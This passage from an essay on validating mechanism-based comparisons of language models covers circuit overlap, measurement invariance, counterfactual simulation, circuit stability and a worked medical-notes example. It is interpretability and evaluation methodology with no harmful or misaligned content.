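*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a circuit measurement can track performance across models. The researchers tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on addition and subtraction written in numerals or in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for numerals, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

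For each model and format, the researchers estimated how much every MLP unit contributed to the model's own answer, and took the top 1% of units as the circuit. They then measured how much each word-based circuit overlapped with the same model's circuit for numerals. Because they compared circuits only within a model, they didn't have to match units between models.

Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.75 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Model size might explain part of the relationship, if larger models both reuse their circuits more and calculate better. The method also requires a format in which the model already does well, since circuits found on numeral problems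 that a model couldn't solve did not predict its accuracy on problems written in words.

The measurement also helped predict which individual problems a model would get right. When a model made little use of its numeral circuit on a problem written in words, it almost always failed. When it used the circuit heavily, it was more likely to succeed but still often failed. The model's uncertainty about its next token is a simpler measure, and in Llama-3.1-8B it predicted success about as well as circuit use did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian.

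## What a mechanism-based comparison would have to show

The results from de Varda and colleagues suggest that a measurement of a model's circuits can track its accuracy. An evaluator who compares two models by their mechanisms has to justify more steps, from ablations and activations in each network to a claim about what both models can do. Psychologists face a similar problem when they infer abilities from test scores, and they call the process of justifying that inference validation.

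Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt this work to machine learning benchmarks in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They argue that researchers should state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would follow from the measurement, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. This procedure suits measurements of mechanisms just as well as benchmark scores. The conditions below correspond to the ways comparisons of circuits have gone wrong.

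| Requirement | How to test it | Result that counts against the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A stated capability and range of conditions | Write down the task, the inputs and what counts as success before examining either model | The conclusion changes with a wording or setting that nobody specified |
| A level of description fixed in advance | Choose the algorithm and the permitted translations on one set of prompts, then apply them unchanged to others | The models match only after researchers loosen the description |
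| Causal use | Ablate and patch the mechanism in both models, with random components and other tasks' circuits as controls | Removing another task's circuit does about as much damage |
| The same downstream role | Change the mechanism's output and follow the effect on later components and on the answer | The same change helps one model and hinders the other |
| A known share of performance that bypasses the mechanism | Disable the mechanism and its backups, and measure the accuracy that remains | One model keeps much more of its accuracy, and the comparison ignores this |
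| A calibrated relation between the mechanism's strength and performance | Estimate the relation separately in each model | The same strength goes with different accuracy |
| Better prediction on new conditions | Predict results from behavior alone, then from behavior and mechanism together, and run the test | Adding the mechanism does not reduce the error |

An evaluator needs everything on this list to claim that one model is better at a task because it has more of the mechanism. The more modest claim that two models solve the task in the same way doesn't require calibration.

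### Stating the claim before looking inside

"Can add" is too vague to compare across models, so a comparison needs a testable definition, such as "gives the right sum of two numbers of up to four digits, written as numerals, under the best of ten prompts." Jo and Wilson point out that wording can shift a model's score, yet benchmark designers usually write only one version of each question. They suggest defining capability as an average over the natural ways of asking. The same problem applies to circuits, because a mechanism found with one prompt template may be partly specific to that template.

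Researchers also need to choose the level of description before they see the results. Two networks for clock arithmetic can share a general strategy but combine the numbers differently, so a researcher who chose afterwards could report either a match or a mismatch. Congruity scores and transfer tests involve such choices too. One safeguard is to settle these choices on half of the prompts and use the other half for the comparison. Researchers need to set thresholds the same way, since Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for judging an interpretation successful may have little theoretical basis.

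### Causal use, with controls

Ablation is only the beginning of a causal test, since removing another task's circuit can do nearly as much harm as removing the task's own. Besides random controls, Barez and colleagues recommend measuring how specific the effect is:

specificity = effect on the target task / total effect on the target task and the control tasks

Suppose that removing some heads lowers accuracy by 40 points on indirect object identification (IOI) and by 10 points on each of three control tasks. The specificity, or IOI's share of the total loss, is 40/70 = 0.57. If the heads mattered equally for all four tasks, it would be 0.25. But adding three more control tasks that also lose 10 points each lowers the specificity to 0.40, even though the heads are the same. Two models' specificity scores are therefore comparable only if the evaluator uses the same control tasks for both.

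Even a specific effect can have the opposite sign in another model, as with the negative mover heads in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 small. An evaluator can detect this by changing the heads' output in each model and checking whether the right answer becomes more or less likely. The effect should also depend on comparable later steps in both models.

### Measurement invariance

Suppose an evaluator can measure the strength of a mechanism in two models on a scale *m* from 0 to 1. In this invented example, accuracy is 0.2 + 0.6*m* in model A and 0.5 + 0.3*m* in model B, so the models can have the same *m* but different accuracies.

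| Strength of the mechanism (*m*) | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When the mechanism's strength is *m* = 0.4 in both models, model A gets 44% of questions right and model B gets 62%, so equal strength does not mean equal ability. Ranking the models by *m* can also reverse their order by accuracy. If *m* is 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B, the mechanism is twice as strong in A, but A is slightly less accurate (56% compared with 59%).

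The example lacks measurement invariance, the condition that an indicator has the same relation to the measured ability in every system compared. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of bias tests in different languages, states that scores from two versions of a test are comparable only if both versions measure the same thing. If the two lines had the same slope but different starting points, the evaluator could still say that a rise of 0.1 in *m* corresponded to the same gain in ability in both models. Comparing the models' levels of ability also requires the starting points to match.

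One of the theories of capability that Jo and Wilson describe helps to explain how two lines could differ. In a cognitive diagnostic model, a test-taker with the required skills still makes a mistake with some "slip" probability, and one without them still succeeds with some "guess" probability, by luck or by a shortcut. Suppose that *m* is the share of questions on which a model uses the mechanism. Then

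accuracy = *m* × (1 − slip) + (1 − *m*) × guess

If the slip probability is 0.2 in both models and the guess probability is 0.2 in A and 0.5 in B, this formula gives the two lines in the example. The mechanism works equally well in both models, and the whole difference comes from the questions on which they don't use it, so an evaluator has to know how much of each model's performance doesn't depend on the mechanism. "Guess" is a slightly misleading name here, because B may have a second method that works half the time.

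Invariance is hard to test. Psychologists usually match people from different groups by ability and check whether they do equally well on the same question. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) notes that such matching is poorly defined when the same language models take a test in several languages, because the language changes how well they do. The study therefore checks only whether questions keep the same order of difficulty in each language. It also found no earlier work that systematically tested benchmarks for invariance across languages.

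For a mechanism, the evaluator would have to match models by some independent measure of ability, which in practice means a behavioral test. The evaluator also needs a way to vary *m*, because a single trained model has only one average value of it. The evaluator could turn down the output of the relevant heads, but backup components may then take over. Earlier checkpoints could also be used, but much else changes during training. The most practical approach may be to compare questions on which a model uses the mechanism with questions on which it doesn't, though the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

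### Evidence about how a model reaches its answer

In educational testing, evidence about how people arrive at their answers is called response-process evidence. It is one of five recognized sources of evidence for an interpretation of test scores. The others are the content of the test, the pattern of answers across its questions, the scores' relations to other measurements, and the consequences of using the test. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies all five to language models and warns of "mechanistic substitution", in which a model produces the right answer by a process other than the one the score's interpretation assumes.

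One of his examples concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. Llama 2 70B did poorly on most tests of it but beat both people and GPT-4 on a test about recognizing a faux pas. The model was biased toward answering that a character did not know something, which happened to be the correct answer on that test. When researchers added stories that implied the character did know, it failed to adjust. GPT-4, by contrast, did not give a definite answer when asked directly whether a character knew something, but answered correctly when asked which was more likely.

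Circuits are an obvious source of response-process evidence. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends ablation for models with public weights because it supports stronger conclusions about which mechanisms contribute to an answer. But Zumbo, Maddox and Care report that researchers in human assessment do not agree on what response-process data are, so there is no settled standard to borrow. Lin also stresses that a questionnaire validated for people doesn't stay valid when a language model fills it in. By the same reasoning, a circuit measurement validated in GPT-2 needs to be validated again in Pythia.

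How much a mechanism can contribute to a comparison depends on what makes a measurement valid. On the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A circuit that causes a model's right answers seems to be the kind of evidence this account requires. However, Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that interpretability has so far explained mainly narrow behaviors, such as addition or recognizing a landmark, and has not produced reliable mappings for broad capabilities such as reasoning.

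Freiesleben prefers to define a capability by its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations to tasks and to other capabilities. According to one well-supported theory of human abilities, people who reason well also tend to have good working memory. An evaluator who adopts that theory for language models should check that reasoning scores rise with working memory scores (convergent evidence) and are unrelated to scores for a distinct ability, such as emotional intelligence (discriminant evidence). If a model reasons very well but has poor working memory, that is a sign that either a test or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben thinks researchers should usually suspect the test first.

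A measurement of a mechanism can be part of such a network. For example, the strength of retrieval heads should correlate with how well models find a passphrase in a long text and answer questions about long documents, and much less with how well they do short sums. If it predicted all three equally well, it would probably be measuring general quality or size. Freiesleben notes that giving many tests to the same model is much easier than giving them to the same person. The number of models is a tighter limit, because estimating correlations takes many models, and those from one family are too similar to count as independent cases.

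Freiesleben's criticism is weaker for a narrow capability. Researchers can state an algorithm for IOI, locate its variables and change them. They are far from being able to do this for reasoning in general, so for now a mechanism-based comparison is much easier to defend for a specific task.

### Predicting which answers are right

The best evidence that mechanisms predict behavior comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). They asked whether knowing how a model solves a task on familiar inputs helps predict which unfamiliar inputs it will get right. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), judging whether a price lies between two limits, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction.

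Their strongest method, counterfactual simulation, requires an algorithm that researchers have already proposed for the task. For IOI, the algorithm has a variable that records whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. The researchers search the residual stream for directions that carry this variable, which they test by patching. They can then assess a new prompt as follows:

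1. Run the model on the new prompt, and record its answer and its activations along the chosen directions.
2. Take a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, and overwrite its activations along those directions with the recorded ones.
3. Check whether the model now gives the matching answer. If it chose the second name in the new prompt, it should now choose the second name in the familiar one.
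4. Repeat this with other familiar prompts and average the results.

A high score means that the variable is enough to produce the answer whatever the rest of the prompt contains, so the model is probably using the mechanism. A low score suggests that the answer depended on something else, so the researchers predict that the answer is wrong. They also tried value probing, which takes less compute but generally did worse. In this method, they train a classifier to read the variable and use the classifier's confidence as the prediction.

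The researchers compared these methods with the model's confidence in its own answer, and with probes trained to predict correctness from activations chosen without regard to their causal role. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. They then changed details of the prompts that shouldn't affect the answer but did make the model less accurate. The table lists five of the ten changes. For the confidence score, it shows the best result among the versions they tried.

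| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | AUC-ROC of confidence | AUC-ROC of counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Prices, different currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Factual recall, different worked examples | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
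| Following an instruction, greater length | 97%, 96% | 0.931 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and it improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. On unchanged prompts its advantage was smaller or absent. It scored 0.999 on IOI, against 0.935 for confidence, but on multiple-choice questions confidence was slightly better (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the exam covers many subjects that share only the multiple-choice format, so the algorithm they tested leaves out most of what the model does to answer.

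They also found that a variable can causally influence the answer without being useful for predicting whether it is correct. Some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly. The model probably computes these easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. An evaluator who found such representations in two models would learn little about which questions either model gets right.

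The study meets the requirement of better prediction more convincingly than most work on circuits, but it predicts whether one model's individual answers are correct and does not rank models. The researchers built each test set to contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A model that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 51% of the time could therefore both have an AUC-ROC of 0.95, because the measure depends only on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. To compare models, an evaluator would also have to estimate how often each model's answers with a given score are right. That estimate would also have to hold on the new inputs, which a good AUC-ROC doesn't guarantee.

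### Using the same circuit for every kind of question

Counterfactual simulation requires a proposed algorithm. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Alan Sun describes a method that requires only dividing a task into different kinds of question. A model that has learned a general procedure should use much the same circuit for all of them. If a model learns a separate procedure for numbers of each length, its limited capacity guarantees that it will fail beyond some length.

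Sun scores every edge in the model by how much performance changes, on average, when he removes it. He does this separately for each kind of question, ranks the edges by their scores, and computes the rank correlation between each pair of rankings. The circuit is stable if the average correlation is high.

He applied this to Gemma-2-2B adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 kinds of question. The rankings fell into about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from most sums with a longer second number, although the order makes no difference to the answer. Accuracy also depended on the order. The model got 70% of sums right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, and 47% when the two-digit number came first.

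A stable circuit is not always desirable. In another experiment, the model phi-1.5 evaluated logical expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression made up only of "not" and "true" or "false" doesn't change its value, yet the model used different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the value, so it was reasonable for the model to use different circuits, and its performance held steady. An evaluator therefore has to know which differences between questions should matter before treating instability as a fault.

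Stability is appealing for comparing models because each model serves as its own reference, so nobody has to match edges between networks. But like any other indicator it needs calibration, since a correlation of 0.6 might go with good performance in one model and poor performance in another. Extracting the circuits may also introduce some of the instability, as it did in the copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues. Sun acknowledges that different circuits can carry out the same algorithm, but treats this as a weakness in the model, arguing that a simpler solution should generalize better. For addition, testing the model on all 64 kinds of question shows the effect of order directly, without circuit analysis.

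### Whether good tests are enough

An instrumentalist, who values a theory for its usefulness and not for describing what is really there, would conclude from the addition example that test results are enough to show which model does better whenever an evaluator can write good tests for the conditions that matter. Examining mechanisms, on this view, adds work and new ways to be wrong. Freiesleben similarly defends talk of capabilities on the grounds that it helps people describe and predict what models do, even if nothing inside a model corresponds to "reasoning".

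Research on ImageNet supports this view. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, models scored about 11 to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. In another study, the ranking of 16 models on ImageNet almost perfectly matched their ranking on other image-classification tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude, without needing to examine any circuits, that ImageNet scores are a good basis for ranking models but a poor one for estimating their accuracy elsewhere.

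Counterfactual simulation needs a separate run for every familiar prompt, so using 20 prompts takes about 20 times as much compute as reading off the model's confidence. It also requires access to the model's activations, which the developers of many leading models don't provide. Two evaluators could also examine the same model in good faith and report different mechanisms. Lee and colleagues point out that several distinct features can each appear to drive the same behavior, with no principled way to decide which one does. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the text that researchers train it on.

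A realist thinks a capability is a state of the model that causes its scores, so two models with the same score may still differ in what the evaluator wanted to measure. This matters in practice when conditions change. ImageNet models kept their ranking on similar new photographs, but small corruptions of the images cut their accuracy sharply. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the model's confidence on the IOI task became a much worse guide to whether its answers were right when the names came from another language, while the causal variable remained an almost perfect one. An evaluator relying on confidence would not have known which of the new answers to doubt.

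The faux pas test gives some support to both sides. Llama 2 70B's score was misleading because of how the model produced its answers, as the realist would expect. But researchers discovered this by writing more stories, not by looking inside the model.

The instrumentalist is probably right about most everyday comparisons, where it is easy to run another test and the test resembles the intended use. The realist has a better case when the relevant conditions are too numerous or too dangerous to test, or when nobody has thought of them. Even then, the mechanism has to help predict something that can't be predicted from behavior alone. Both sides can accept that standard, since instrumentalists don't object to measurements that predict well.

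### Two models reading medical notes

Suppose a hospital wants a model that can find a patient's drug dose in long ward notes. Models A and B come from different developers, and each finds the right dose in 78% of a set of test notes. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The evaluator defines the capability as reading English notes on up to 40 patients and giving the named patient's current dose. The definition covers five wordings of the question and both common and uncommon doses, though most doses in the test notes happen to be common. The evaluator then fixes a description of the mechanism, in which the model represents the position of the patient's entry and later heads use that position to copy the dose. This resembles the entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B. The evaluator allows only linear translations and uses half of the notes to find the relevant directions in each model.

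On the other half, patching the position from one note into another makes both models answer with the dose listed at the new position, so the representation has the same downstream role in both. Ablating these directions does far more damage than ablating random directions or the ones the models use to add two doses. Finding a patient's date of birth would be a poor control task, because it probably requires the same position.

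The evaluator next runs counterfactual simulation on each note. Model A's answer depends on the position in 85% of notes, and model B's in 60%. When it does, both models are right 90% of the time. When it doesn't, A is right only 10% of the time, but B is right 60% of the time. These figures reproduce the equal scores:

A: 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78

B: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.78

Model A uses the mechanism more often than Model B but is no more accurate on these notes, so ranking the models by how often they use it would be a mistake here. But the evaluator finds that most of the answers Model B gives without the mechanism are the usual dose of the drug. That shortcut works only because most patients in the notes receive the usual dose.

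This gives the evaluator a prediction to test. In notes where every dose is unusual, the shortcut should fail. If both models use the mechanism as often and as accurately as before, and never succeed without it, A should get 0.85 × 0.90 = 77% right and B only 0.60 × 0.90 = 54%. The models' equal scores on the original notes would not predict this difference.

The evaluator writes 500 such notes and runs both models on them. If A scored 75% and the other model 56%, that would be good evidence for the comparison and a reason to prefer A for patients on unusual doses. An instrumentalist could fairly reply that a better set of test notes would have included unusual doses from the start. Knowing the mechanism would still have helped the evaluator see which notes to add.

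If both models instead scored about 70%, the prediction would be wrong. B may look up the patient's entry more often when a dose is unusual, so its 60% rate of using the mechanism on ordinary notes doesn't carry over to these. The evaluator would then have to measure the rate again on the new notes, and find out what changes it, before using the mechanism to predict how B will do on other notes.
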